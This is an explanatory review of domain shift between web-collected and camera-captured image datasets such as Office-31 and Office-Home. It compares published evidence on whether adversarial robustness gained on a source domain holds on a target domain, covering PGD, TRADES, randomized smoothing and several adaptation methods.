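# Domain shift between web-collected and real-world image datasets and its effect on adversarial robustness

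## The image collections, domain shift and adversarial robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class, such as "mug" or "stapler", from a fixed list. Developers normally build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures and test it on other pictures from the same collection. In use, the pictures may be of a different kind. For example, a network trained on pictures of staplers from an online shop's catalogue may have to recognise staplers in pictures taken by a cheap camera on a desk. Researchers call a set of images collected in one way a domain. Domain shift occurs when two domains have the same classes but different image statistics. The classifier is trained on labelled images from the source domain and has to work on images from the target domain.

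Adversarial robustness concerns a different kind of failure. Someone with access to a network can compute a change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network's answer wrong. A robust classifier keeps its answer under such changes. For years, researchers rarely studied domain shift and adversarial robustness together. In *Robustified Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Chao and Yan (2020) believed they were the first to try to make domain adaptation robust. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) observed that most researchers still tested robustness on images from the same distribution as the training set.

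### Office-31 and Office-Home

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of pictures of everyday objects. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) introduced the older one, which later papers call Office-31 or Office, in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*. It covers 31 classes, from backpacks to trash cans, in three domains. The Amazon images are product photographs that the group downloaded from amazon.com. For the other two domains, the group photographed five different objects per class with a digital SLR camera (the DSLR domain) and a simple webcam (the Webcam domain). DSLR and Webcam therefore show the same objects, while the Amazon images show different ones.

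The version in use today has 4,110 images, which Zhang and colleagues list as 2,817 from Amazon, 795 from Webcam and 498 from DSLR. The 2010 paper lists 4,652 images in total but only 423 from DSLR. Part of the difference in totals probably comes from two side collections of 17 individual products, roughly 570 images, which the 2010 group assembled for a separate experiment, but these don't explain the different DSLR counts. The camera domains are small in either version. With five objects in each of 31 classes, the 795 webcam images show each of the 155 objects about five times, and one image changes Webcam accuracy by about an eighth of a percentage point.

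Merchants' product photographs have studio lighting, a plain background or none, medium resolution and usually one standard viewpoint. The webcam images measure 640 by 480 pixels, have visible noise and colour and white-balance errors, and show the object in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings. Saenko and colleagues list changes in camera, resolution, lighting, background, viewpoint and post-processing as the usual causes of visual domain shift. Going from Amazon to Webcam (written A→W) changes nearly all of these at once, so a drop in performance on A→W does not show which of them caused it.

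DSLR and Webcam are much closer together. The SLR images have a far higher resolution, at 4288 by 2848 pixels, but most networks take small inputs (224 by 224 pixels is common), so most of the extra detail is lost before classification. Four of the six source-target pairs in Office-31 cross between web and camera images (A→W, A→D, W→A and D→A), while D→W and W→D involve only camera images, so an average over all six pairs mixes results from two quite different situations.

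Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built Office-Home because they thought the existing collections too small for deep learning. It has about 15,500 images in 65 classes and four domains: Art (paintings, sketches and other artistic depictions), Clipart, Product and Real World. The Product images come from amazon.com and have no background, much like the Amazon domain of Office-31. The group downloaded the Real World and Art images from sites such as Flickr and DeviantArt. The paper describes the Real World objects as "captured with a regular camera", but the group did not photograph them itself, as Saenko's group did. Voxel51, a software company that distributes a copy of the collection, says in its *Dataset Card for Office-Home* that a crawler went through search engines and image directories for around 120 kinds of object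 and returned over 100,000 pictures, which the curators then filtered.

| Collection | Domain | Images | Origin of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Amazon | 2,817 | Merchants' photographs, from the web |
| Office-31 | Webcam | 795 | The researchers' own webcam |
| Office-31 | DSLR | 498 | The researchers' own SLR camera |
| Office-Home | Art | 2,427 | Artistic depictions, from the web |
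| Office-Home | Clipart | 4,365 | Clipart websites |
| Office-Home | Product | 4,439 | Merchants' photographs, from the web |
| Office-Home | Real World | 4,357 | Strangers' photographs, from the web |

The Office-Home counts come from *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026). They add up to 15,588, matching Voxel51's total.

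Only Office-31 can answer the question in its literal form, because it contrasts web pictures with pictures taken for the dataset with a known camera. The Office-Home pair Product→Real World contrasts two kinds of web picture. The Real World images are photographs, but people chose to upload them, the curators filtered them by hand for quality, size and content, and they come from many different cameras (the smallest image is 88 by 80 pixels, the largest 6500 by 4900). Office-Home is still useful evidence on the effect of a change of background and setting, but it provides little evidence on the effect of a poor sensor.

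The same experiments also use four other collections. PACS has just under 10,000 images in seven classes, spread across photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VisDA-2017 has 12 classes, with 152,409 synthetic images rendered from 3D models and 55,400 real images. VLCS combines photographs from four older research datasets and treats each dataset as a domain. TerraIncognita consists of wildlife pictures from automatic camera traps, with one domain for each camera location.

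### What the shift costs, and two ways of coping with it

Each domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an image and its label, and domain shift means that the source distribution $P_s(X,Y)$ differs from the target distribution $P_t(X,Y)$. Training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart gives a rough measure of the shift. If that classifier has error rate $e$, the approximate distance between the domains is $2(1-2e)$, which is zero when the classifier does no better than chance and two when it makes no errors.

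Domain shift can severely reduce accuracy even without an adversary. In 2010, Saenko and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the most similar training image. With Amazon training images, its accuracy was 33% on other Amazon images but 3% on Webcam images, the same as guessing among the 31 classes. With DSLR training images, accuracy fell far less, from 31% on other DSLR images to 25% on Webcam images. These experiments used the hand-designed image features of the time, and much of the gap has since closed.

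Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) closed a good part of the gap. In UDA, the developer has labelled source images and unlabelled target images. This is often realistic, since pictures from a new camera cost almost nothing but labelling them takes a person's time. Researchers commonly train on all the target images without their labels, then use the labels to measure accuracy on those same images. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside half of each target domain for testing.

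The best-known UDA method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), consists of an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), a classifier that predicts the object's class from those features, and a discriminator that predicts from the same features which domain the image came from. Training improves the discriminator while adjusting the encoder so that the discriminator fails but the classifier still succeeds on the labelled source images. If this works, the features of a webcam mug and a catalogue mug become hard to tell apart, and a classifier trained on one also works on the other. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between encoder and discriminator. DANN uses no perturbed images, and its training objective does not reward resistance to them.

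Venkateswara and colleagues, using an older network, measured DANN's accuracy at 72.7% on A→W and 96.5% on D→W. *Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yin, Zheng and Liu, 2024), which uses the larger ResNet-50 on Office-31, reports 91.2% for DANN on A→W. The shift from catalogue to webcam has therefore become fairly manageable on ordinary images.

Domain generalization is the harder setting. The developer trains on one or more source domains, such as Art, Clipart and Product, and tests on a target domain, such as Real World, without having seen any target data, labelled or unlabelled. Model selection must also use only source images, so Alhamoud and colleagues pick the model with the best results on held-out source data and run it on the target without further adjustment. They distinguish this from transfer learning, in which the developer does a final round of training on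 target data and the classes may also change. Descriptions of robustness as "transferring" can blur this distinction, but a result from one setting need not hold in the other.

### Attacks, defences and scores

Write $f_\theta$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from the truth. An attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that does most harm within a fixed budget $\epsilon$:

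$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The condition under the "max" limits how much each pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. The experiments on Office-31 and Office-Home mostly use budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

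$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_k}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any pixel that exceeds the budget. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. AutoAttack runs a standard ensemble of different attacks and is usually stronger. On VisDA-2017, Yin and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 34.7% of images correctly under PGD-20, 34.4% under PGD with a hundred steps, and 29.8% under AutoAttack. More PGD steps hardly lowered accuracy, but other attacks caused errors that PGD had not. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

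Adversarial training, the most common defence, puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images the inner step runs a short PGD attack against the network as it currently stands, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. To soften the loss, Alhamoud and colleagues train on a mixture, with equal weight on clean and attacked versions. TRADES, a widely used variant, separates the two aims:

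$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and the developer sets its weight, $\beta$.

Domain shift complicates these formulas because adversarial training needs the label $y$, and target images have no labels under UDA. A developer can run the defence on source images only and hope that the effect extends to the target. Another option is to use pseudo-labels, which are classes predicted for the target images by a previously trained network and used in place of true labels. The second term of TRADES contains no label, so it can run on target images directly. However, it rewards consistent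 predictions even when they are wrong.

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Retained share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. One of Alhamoud and colleagues' adversarially trained networks for Office-Home had 72.0% clean accuracy on its source domains and 52.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, a retained share of 73%. On unseen target domains, it had 52.2% clean accuracy and 34.0% robust accuracy, a retained share of 65%. Robust accuracy fell by about a third between source and target, while the retained share fell by about a tenth, so reporting only one of these measures can change how robust the network appears.

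The share of clean accuracy that a network retains under attack should not exceed 100%, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Published tables occasionally show higher values. Desale and colleagues report a network with 81.5% clean accuracy and 83.5% accuracy under attack on the PACS cartoon-to-sketch pair, which suggests a fault in the attack or in the counting.

In Yin and colleagues' tests, an undefended DANN network that scored 91.2% on A→W kept 2.8% under PGD-20 at 8/255, a retained share of 3%. Adaptation had overcome most of the domain shift but had not made the network robust to attack. What happens when a developer addresses both problems remains open. One question is whether a network trained to withstand perturbed catalogue photographs will also withstand perturbed webcam shots. Another is whether an attacker with only catalogue pictures and a network trained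 on them can craft perturbations that work against a different network classifying webcam images. It is also unclear how far a robust accuracy reported for one domain, or the ranking of methods it implies, holds in another.

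## The view that robustness carries over to new domains

The simplest way to protect a classifier on a new domain is to run adversarial training on the labelled source images only. This works only if the robustness carries over to the new images. Some researchers think that it mostly does, and there is a plausible mechanism for this. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixel values, and there is no obvious reason why a network that no longer reacts to such changes in product photographs would react to them in snapshots. These researchers can also cite a large set of measurements by Alhamoud and colleagues, who made networks robust on several domains and then attacked them on an unseen domain.

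### Training on all domains but one

The experiments use DomainBed, a standard framework for testing domain generalization, and cover PACS, Office-Home, VLCS and TerraIncognita. For each collection, Alhamoud and colleagues set one domain aside, trained a ResNet-50 on the others and measured its accuracy on both the source domains and the unseen one. In a workshop version of the paper, they explain that they repeated this with every domain as the target and averaged the results, so the Office-Home figures combine Art, Clipart, Product and Real World as targets. Each figure is also a mean over four runs with different random seeds.

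Each network had ordinary training, PGD augmentation (the group's mixture of clean and attacked images, here with five PGD steps), or TRADES with β = 3. The budget was 2/255 in both training and testing. All the networks started from ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million labelled web photographs, so "unseen" here means unseen since pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

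| Collection | Training | Source, clean | Source, AutoAttack | Unseen, clean | Unseen, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Undefended | 94.69 | 1.56 | 80.24 | 0.34 |
| PACS | PGD augmentation | 92.83 | 76.00 | 75.29 | 56.69 |
| PACS | TRADES | 91.16 | 79.89 | 72.32 | 57.96 |
| Office-Home | Undefended | 77.08 | 0.03 | 58.88 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | PGD augmentation | 72.04 | 52.32 | 52.19 | 34.03 |
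| Office-Home | TRADES | 69.12 | 54.52 | 48.47 | 35.79 |
| VLCS | Undefended | 84.34 | 0.00 | 74.55 | 0.00 |
| VLCS | PGD augmentation | 79.70 | 58.76 | 69.15 | 47.12 |
| VLCS | TRADES | 78.58 | 63.01 | 69.36 | 52.78 |
| TerraIncognita | Undefended | 86.72 | 0.00 | 44.10 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | PGD augmentation | 71.62 | 52.85 | 27.53 | 3.96 |
| TerraIncognita | TRADES | 69.81 | 58.64 | 25.27 | 5.49 |

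AutoAttack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero on every domain. Defended networks for PACS, Office-Home and VLCS still correctly classify between 34% and 58% of attacked images from the unseen domain. That is between 65% and 84% of their robust accuracy on the source domains, and part of the gap arises because the networks recognise fewer objects on a new domain even without an attack. Doubling the attack budget to 4/255 lowered the share retained to between 60% and 78%. The experiments stop at that budget, but much of the work on Office-31 uses 8/255.

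Robustness did not carry over to new domains in TerraIncognita. PGD augmentation gave about as much robustness on its source domains as on those of Office-Home (52.9% against 52.3%), but accuracy under attack was only 4.0% at an unseen camera location. TRADES did little better. Even without an attack, the shift cut the undefended network's accuracy by about half. Lower clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however, because at the new location the attack reduced the accuracy of the network with PGD augmentation from 27.5% to 4.0%. This result counts against the view that robustness carries over, because TerraIncognita's shift is from one set of real cameras and backgrounds to another. That is arguably closer to the move from a catalogue to a webcam than a shift from photographs to sketches is.

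### What goes with robustness on the unseen domain

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that higher robustness on the source domains goes with higher robustness on the unseen one. At 2/255, TRADES beat PGD augmentation on both the source and unseen domains in all four collections. The pattern also held where PGD augmentation was ahead. On PACS at 4/255, it beat TRADES on the source domains (66.4% against 53.1%) and on the unseen domain (45.5% against 35.2%). The only exception among the eight comparisons is Office-Home at 4/255, where TRADES was slightly behind on the source domains and slightly ahead on the unseen one, but its source results varied so much from run to run that the ranking is uncertain.

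This suggests that a developer who has no target data can choose between two defences using source images alone. The developer still can't use those images to predict how robust the chosen network will be on a new domain. Office-Home and TerraIncognita had nearly the same source robustness under PGD augmentation, but their results on unseen domains differed by 30 percentage points.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy on unseen domains, usually by more than on the source domains. On Office-Home, PGD augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on the source domains and 6.7 points on the unseen one, and TRADES lowered it by 8.0 and 10.4 points. On PACS, PGD augmentation lowered it by 1.9 points on the source domains and 5.0 points on the unseen one. Developers who measure this loss on source images will therefore tend to underestimate it for new domains.

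Robust training did not improve clean accuracy on unseen domains in any of the four collections. This surprised Alhamoud and colleagues because earlier research had suggested that adversarially trained networks rely more on objects' shape and less on their texture, which ought to help with a shift from photographs to drawings. Robust networks had also outperformed ordinary ones on a variety of new tasks in transfer learning. The group's explanation is that transfer learning includes a final round of training on target data, and robust features may be a better starting point for that round without being better when used without further training. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, since none of them includes such a round.

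The question remains open outside images. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) makes the opposite claim in its title, for audio recordings, and its literature review cites several studies in which adversarial training raised accuracy under a shift. The review also describes the effect on clean-data performance as debated. It cites earlier work for the claim that networks trained with PGD or TRADES keep their robustness on unseen domains, so it does not independently confirm the image results.

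### One source domain at a time

Averages over held-out domains don't show the results for individual pairs of domains, such as product photographs and everyday ones. Alhamoud and colleagues also left out Office-31, on which other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) reports results for each pair in Office-Home. It mainly studies a defence that also trains on target images, but for comparison it includes adversarial training and TRADES on the labelled images of a single source domain. The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 2/255, and each was repeated three times. The table gives the clean accuracy of the TRADES networks, followed by their accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent.

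| Source | Art as target | Clipart as target | Product as target | Real World as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | – | 46.1 / 31.5 | 50.4 / 29.5 | 58.8 / 33.4 |
| Clipart | 30.6 / 15.1 | – | 48.6 / 32.8 | 50.2 / 28.7 |
| Product | 29.5 / 12.5 | 45.7 / 30.9 | – | 54.5 / 32.1 |
| Real World | 45.6 / 26.5 | 53.9 / 41.0 | 66.9 / 47.4 | – |

On Product→Real World, the pair closest to the catalogue case, the network withstood the attack on 32.1% of images, the same as with plain adversarial training. An undefended DANN network had higher clean accuracy, at 60.0%, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack. Over the twelve pairs, source-only TRADES averaged 48.4% clean accuracy and 30.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.4% and 0.4% for the undefended network. Robust accuracy was nearly four times as high on Real World→Product as on Product→Art.

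The proportion of robust accuracy retained after the shift agrees well with the earlier experiments. Under PGD, the source-only TRADES networks of Wang and colleagues averaged 47.5% on source test images and 31.5% on target images, so they kept 66%. Those of Alhamoud and colleagues scored 56.1% and 36.1%, so they kept 64%. With the simpler form of adversarial training, the proportions were 66% and 65%. The agreement is not fully independent, because both groups built on DomainBed and started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, but one group trained on a single domain and the other on three. About two-thirds looks like a fair estimate for Office-Home at this small budget.

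Wang and colleagues' test may be slightly generous because its target domains were not strictly unseen. They started every defence from a DANN network that had already trained on unlabelled target images, and they chose the training settings using a small set of labelled target images.

Wang and colleagues themselves conclude from these rows that robustness "does not transfer well". The two groups largely agree on the numbers but make different comparisons. Alhamoud and colleagues compare a source-trained defence with no defence. On Office-Home, the defended model is robust on roughly a third of images and the undefended model on none. Wang and colleagues compare source-only training with defences that also use unlabelled target images, the best of which averaged 41.6% under AutoAttack. Source-only training thus provides a large part of the best robustness achieved on these pairs, but falls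 more than ten points short of it.

The favourable reading does not hold for every pair of domains. On VisDA-2017, source-only TRADES trained on synthetic images had 16.4% accuracy on real images under AutoAttack. That was most of its clean accuracy, which was only 18.6%, compared with 67.4% for the undefended DANN network.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Certified robustness rests on a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a model's answer, so it does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. Alhamoud and colleagues used randomized smoothing to test whether this kind of robustness also carries over to new domains.

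The method turns an ordinary classifier $f_\theta$ into a smoothed one, $g_\theta$. To classify an image $x$, the developer makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs $f_\theta$ on all the copies and averages the outputs:

$$g_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which the developer chooses. Let $p_A$ be the average score of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the averages can change only by a limited amount. A clear winner therefore stays the winner for some distance around the image. That distance is the certified radius:

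$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Nobody can compute the averages exactly for a large network, so the group estimated $p_A$ from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, allowing a failure probability of one in a thousand, and set $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1-p_A$. The radius then simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is zero when $p_A$ is 50%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 when $p_A$ is 90% and 1.16 when it is 99%.

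These radii are not comparable with the budgets used for AutoAttack, because the radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 produces a perturbation with a length of about 3, which a certificate with a radius of 1 would not cover.

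The proof does not depend on where an image came from, so a certificate for a webcam shot is as valid as one for a catalogue photograph. But it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong. On a new domain, the smoothed classifier may be right less often, and its top class may lead by a smaller margin. Certified accuracy at radius $R$ reflects both changes, because it is the fraction of images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $R$.

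The most favourable figure for this view comes from PACS, where the average certified radius of the ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller on the unseen domain than on the source domains. However, Alhamoud and colleagues describe this as an average over correctly classified images. If so, it excludes the images that the network gets wrong, which are more common on the unseen domain. In a related test with noise of standard deviation 0.25, accuracy was 91.4% on the source domains and 75.1% on the unseen one. In that case, the network's correct answers remained about as secure on the new domain, but it gave fewer of them.

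The related test also shows why smoothing works on new domains. It compared networks trained on noisy images with networks trained without them. At a noise level of 0.5, noise training raised accuracy from 23.6% to 86.4% on the source domains and from 21.2% to 68.7% on the unseen domain. About three-quarters of the gain thus carried over to a kind of image the network had never seen, with or without noise. This is fairly direct support for the mechanism behind the optimistic view, at least for random noise.

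The evidence is weaker for geometric changes than for pixel noise. DeformRS, an extension of smoothing, adds noise to the parameters of a geometric deformation, such as the angle of a rotation, and certifies a range of angles instead of a range of pixel changes. Alhamoud and colleagues applied it to rotation, translation, scaling and two more general kinds of distortion, and report that a considerable part of the certified robustness carried over to the unseen domain. In their accuracy tests, though, training on strongly rotated images raised accuracy by 20 points on the source domains and only 4 on the unseen one. Robustness to pixel noise seems to transfer better than robustness to rotation.

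Replacing the ResNet-50 with a stronger network, the transformer ViT-Base, increased the average certified radius on the unseen domain for all the deformations. Visual similarity between the source and target domains did not predict how much robustness carried over.

### An unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a shift between hospitals, rather than one designed as a contrast of styles. The Camelyon17 dataset contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to identify whether an image contains a tumour. They trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, again with a budget of 2/255. Without a defence, accuracy under AutoAttack was below 1% on both source and unseen data. With PGD augmentation it was 83.3% at the source hospitals and 61.0% at the unseen one, and with TRADES it was 85.9% and 67.6%.

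At the new hospital, the network with PGD augmentation had only slightly lower clean accuracy than the undefended one (91.4% against 93.6%). Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the differences between hospitals' images may resemble pixel perturbations, in which case adversarial training would partly prepare a network for the shift. They did not test this explanation.

The certified results were less reassuring. Under pixel perturbations, certified accuracy fell four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS, which the group calls concerning. The comparison is a little loose, since their headline figure for PACS is a 6% fall in average radius, while the hospital comparison uses certified accuracy. But the AutoAttack results are consistent with it. For the network with PGD augmentation, clean accuracy fell by 4 points and robust accuracy by 22 at the new hospital. Testing only on ordinary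 images would have shown little sign of the loss in robust accuracy.

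## The view that source-domain training leaves the target domain exposed

Results on Office-31, which Alhamoud and colleagues left out, are much less reassuring. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to withstand perturbed Amazon catalogue images and then adapted it to Webcam. It classified 89.4% of clean webcam images correctly but only 18.8% of attacked ones. If they had tested it only on clean images, the adaptation would have looked successful. They conclude that robustness learned on the source is hard to transfer because adaptation never aligns the two domains exactly.

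A misalignment between source and target features that is too small to affect clean accuracy can still greatly reduce robust accuracy. UDA moves the features of target images close to those of source images, but a small distance remains. Adversarial training on the source makes the network's predictions stable in a small neighbourhood around each source image. A webcam mug whose features differ slightly from those of the catalogue mugs may still be on the right side of the decision boundary, so the network recognises it. But moving its features in some directions takes them outside the neighbourhoods that training covered. Natural variation rarely moves an image in exactly one of those directions, but an attacker searches for them.

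Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this concern. In standard adaptation theory, a network's error on the target is at most the sum of three quantities: its error on the source, a measure of the distance between the domains, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The limit for error under attack has the same three parts, but the distance and the combined error are calculated with target images altered by the worst perturbations an attacker can make. DANN and similar methods reduce only the distance to the clean target images. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it identifies possible sources of error under attack without showing that those errors occur.

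### Experiments on Office-31 and handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues started from two existing adaptation methods, ADDA and SRDC. ADDA trains a network on the source domain, then uses a discriminator to fit a separate encoder to the target domain. SRDC, which is more accurate, clusters target images on the assumption that the classes have a similar structure in both domains.

The group compared three baselines for each method. The first had no adversarial training, the second had adversarial training on the labelled source images, and the third added training on unlabelled target images with the TRADES penalty for differing predictions. On Office-31, all the networks were ResNet-50s, and the attack was PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Each figure is the mean of three runs.

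The group held back half of each target domain for testing because a network trained on pairs of clean and perturbed target images should not be tested on the same images. The two halves may still overlap in content, because Webcam has several pictures of each object and the group does not mention separating the halves by object. A random split would put pictures of the same stapler, for example, in both halves.

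The table gives accuracy in percent for A→W and W→A. CURDA is the group's own method.

| Adaptation method | Adversarial training | A→W, clean | A→W, attacked | W→A, clean | W→A, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDA | None | 90.6 | 0.2 | 60.8 | 0.1 |
| ADDA | Source | 89.4 | 18.8 | 57.8 | 7.2 |
| ADDA | Source and target | 46.5 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| ADDA | CURDA | 88.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
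| SRDC | None | 91.7 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| SRDC | Source | 90.6 | 61.2 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| SRDC | Source and target | 66.8 | 43.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 |
| SRDC | CURDA | 90.5 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 67.0 |

Source training gives little protection in either direction with ADDA, but a good deal with SRDC. The two source-trained networks for A→W differ by about one percentage point in clean accuracy but by 42 points under attack. The claim that source robustness doesn't transfer therefore rests mainly on the ADDA results.

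The digit experiments show a similar contrast. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M places the MNIST digits on patches of colour photographs. Across three source-target pairs, source-trained ADDA networks were 9.3% to 12.3% accurate under attack, while SRDC networks were 34.5% to 76.2% accurate. ADDA accuracy was lowest on MNIST→MNIST-M, where the perturbation budget was 0.3 on the source but only 0.031 on the target. A network trained against large perturbations of plain digits failed against much smaller ones once the digits had a photographic background. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the features of an ADDA network in two dimensions for MNIST→USPS, and most of the perturbed target digits lay away from the source digits.

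If the remaining gap between domains were the whole explanation, source training should work much better on D→W and W→D, because the two camera domains are very similar. With ADDA, it works better on these pairs but still not well. The retained share is 35% and 38%, compared with 12% to 21% on the four pairs that cross between web and camera images. With SRDC, the distance between the domains made no visible difference. The retained share is between 64% and 70% on all six pairs and is lowest on D→W.

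Another explanation is that ADDA's adaptation step erases robustness the network had already acquired. That step uses only clean target images and, as with DANN, does not train the encoder to resist perturbation, so the encoder may drift away from the robust solution. Attacking the same network on webcam images before and after adaptation would distinguish this explanation from Zhang and colleagues', but their tables include results only for adapted networks on the target domain.

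### Fixing the target images to source features

Adding label-free training on the target did not solve the problem. On A→W, it doubled ADDA's accuracy under attack but cut its clean accuracy from 89.4% to 46.5%. With SRDC, it lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on all four pairs that cross between web and camera images. Zhang and colleagues explain that the penalty depends only on whether the network gives the same answer for the clean and perturbed versions of an image. If an attack makes the network classify a perturbed mug as a stapler, the network can lower the penalty by classifying the clean mug as a stapler too.

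Their remedy, CURDA, gives the target images something fixed to hold on to. It first trains a source network on perturbed, labelled source images. Besides the usual classification loss, a contrastive loss draws images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart, which leaves wider margins between them. The group then freezes this network, so that its features for the source images no longer change, and trains a second network for the target. For a fixed source feature $u$ and a target feature $v$ at distance $D(u,v)$, the additional loss is:

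$$\ell(u,v)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(u,v)^2 & \text{if the classes match}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\;m-D(u,v)\big)^2 & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

The loss pulls both the clean and the perturbed version of each target image towards source images of the same class, and pushes them away from source images of other classes until the distance reaches the margin $m$. Clean and perturbed mugs end up close together because both move towards the catalogue mugs. Since the source features are fixed, a perturbed image cannot pull its clean version into the wrong class.

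The method needs a class for each target image, so it uses pseudo-labels. The frozen source network supplies them at first, and the target network supplies them once its training is stable. On Office-31, the loss excludes any image whose pseudo-label has a confidence below 85%.

When the fixed source features were removed, the ADDA version fell to 46.5% clean accuracy and 37.7% under attack on A→W, the same as plain training on both domains. Without the penalty for differing answers, it still reached 86.9% and 85.4%. The improvement thus comes almost entirely from tying target images to a class. The absolute figures call for some caution, because retaining 98% of clean accuracy at 8/255 is very high and PGD was the only attack tested. But the gap from the baselines is large enough that a somewhat stronger attack would probably not reverse it.

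### The entanglement argument

Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, attribute the limited effect of conventional adversarial training under UDA to the lack of target labels. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that adaptation and adversarial training also interfere with each other when applied to the same network, a problem they call entanglement.

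The argument begins with an inequality. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the network assigns to a clean target image, $h(\tilde{x})$ the class it assigns to the perturbed version, and $y$ the true class. When the network is wrong about the perturbed image, there are two possibilities: it gave a different answer for the clean image, or it gave the same wrong answer for both. The error rate under attack therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two corresponding rates:

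$$\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq y]\;\le\;\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq h(x)]+\Pr[h(x)\neq y]$$

Huang and colleagues define the target risk as the error on perturbed images plus the error on clean ones. Adding the clean error to both sides gives their Proposition 1, here for the simple case in which every mistake counts as one:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq y]+\Pr[h(x)\neq y]}_{\text{target risk}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq h(x)]}_{\text{disagreement}}\;+\;2\,\underbrace{\Pr[h(x)\neq y]}_{\text{clean error}}$$

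A network is robust if its clean error is low and its predictions on clean and perturbed images rarely disagree. Huang and colleagues expect that training without labels can't lower both clean error and disagreement. The attacker chooses $\tilde{x}$ so that $h(\tilde{x})$ is wrong, and training then tries to make $h(x)$ and $h(\tilde{x})$ agree. It can do this by correcting the prediction for the perturbed image or by making the clean prediction wrong too. The classification loss would penalize the second outcome if there were a label, but without one, only the indirect pressure of adaptation discourages it. If the clean prediction was already wrong, making the two agree reinforces the error.

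Their experiments on Office-31 seem to support this. They used CDAN, a relative of DANN whose discriminator also uses the network's class predictions. Averaged over the six pairs, adversarial training raised CDAN's accuracy under attack from 34.7% to 59.1% but lowered its clean accuracy from 88.2% to 69.9%. The training procedure also used perturbed target images, so this is not a test of source-only training.

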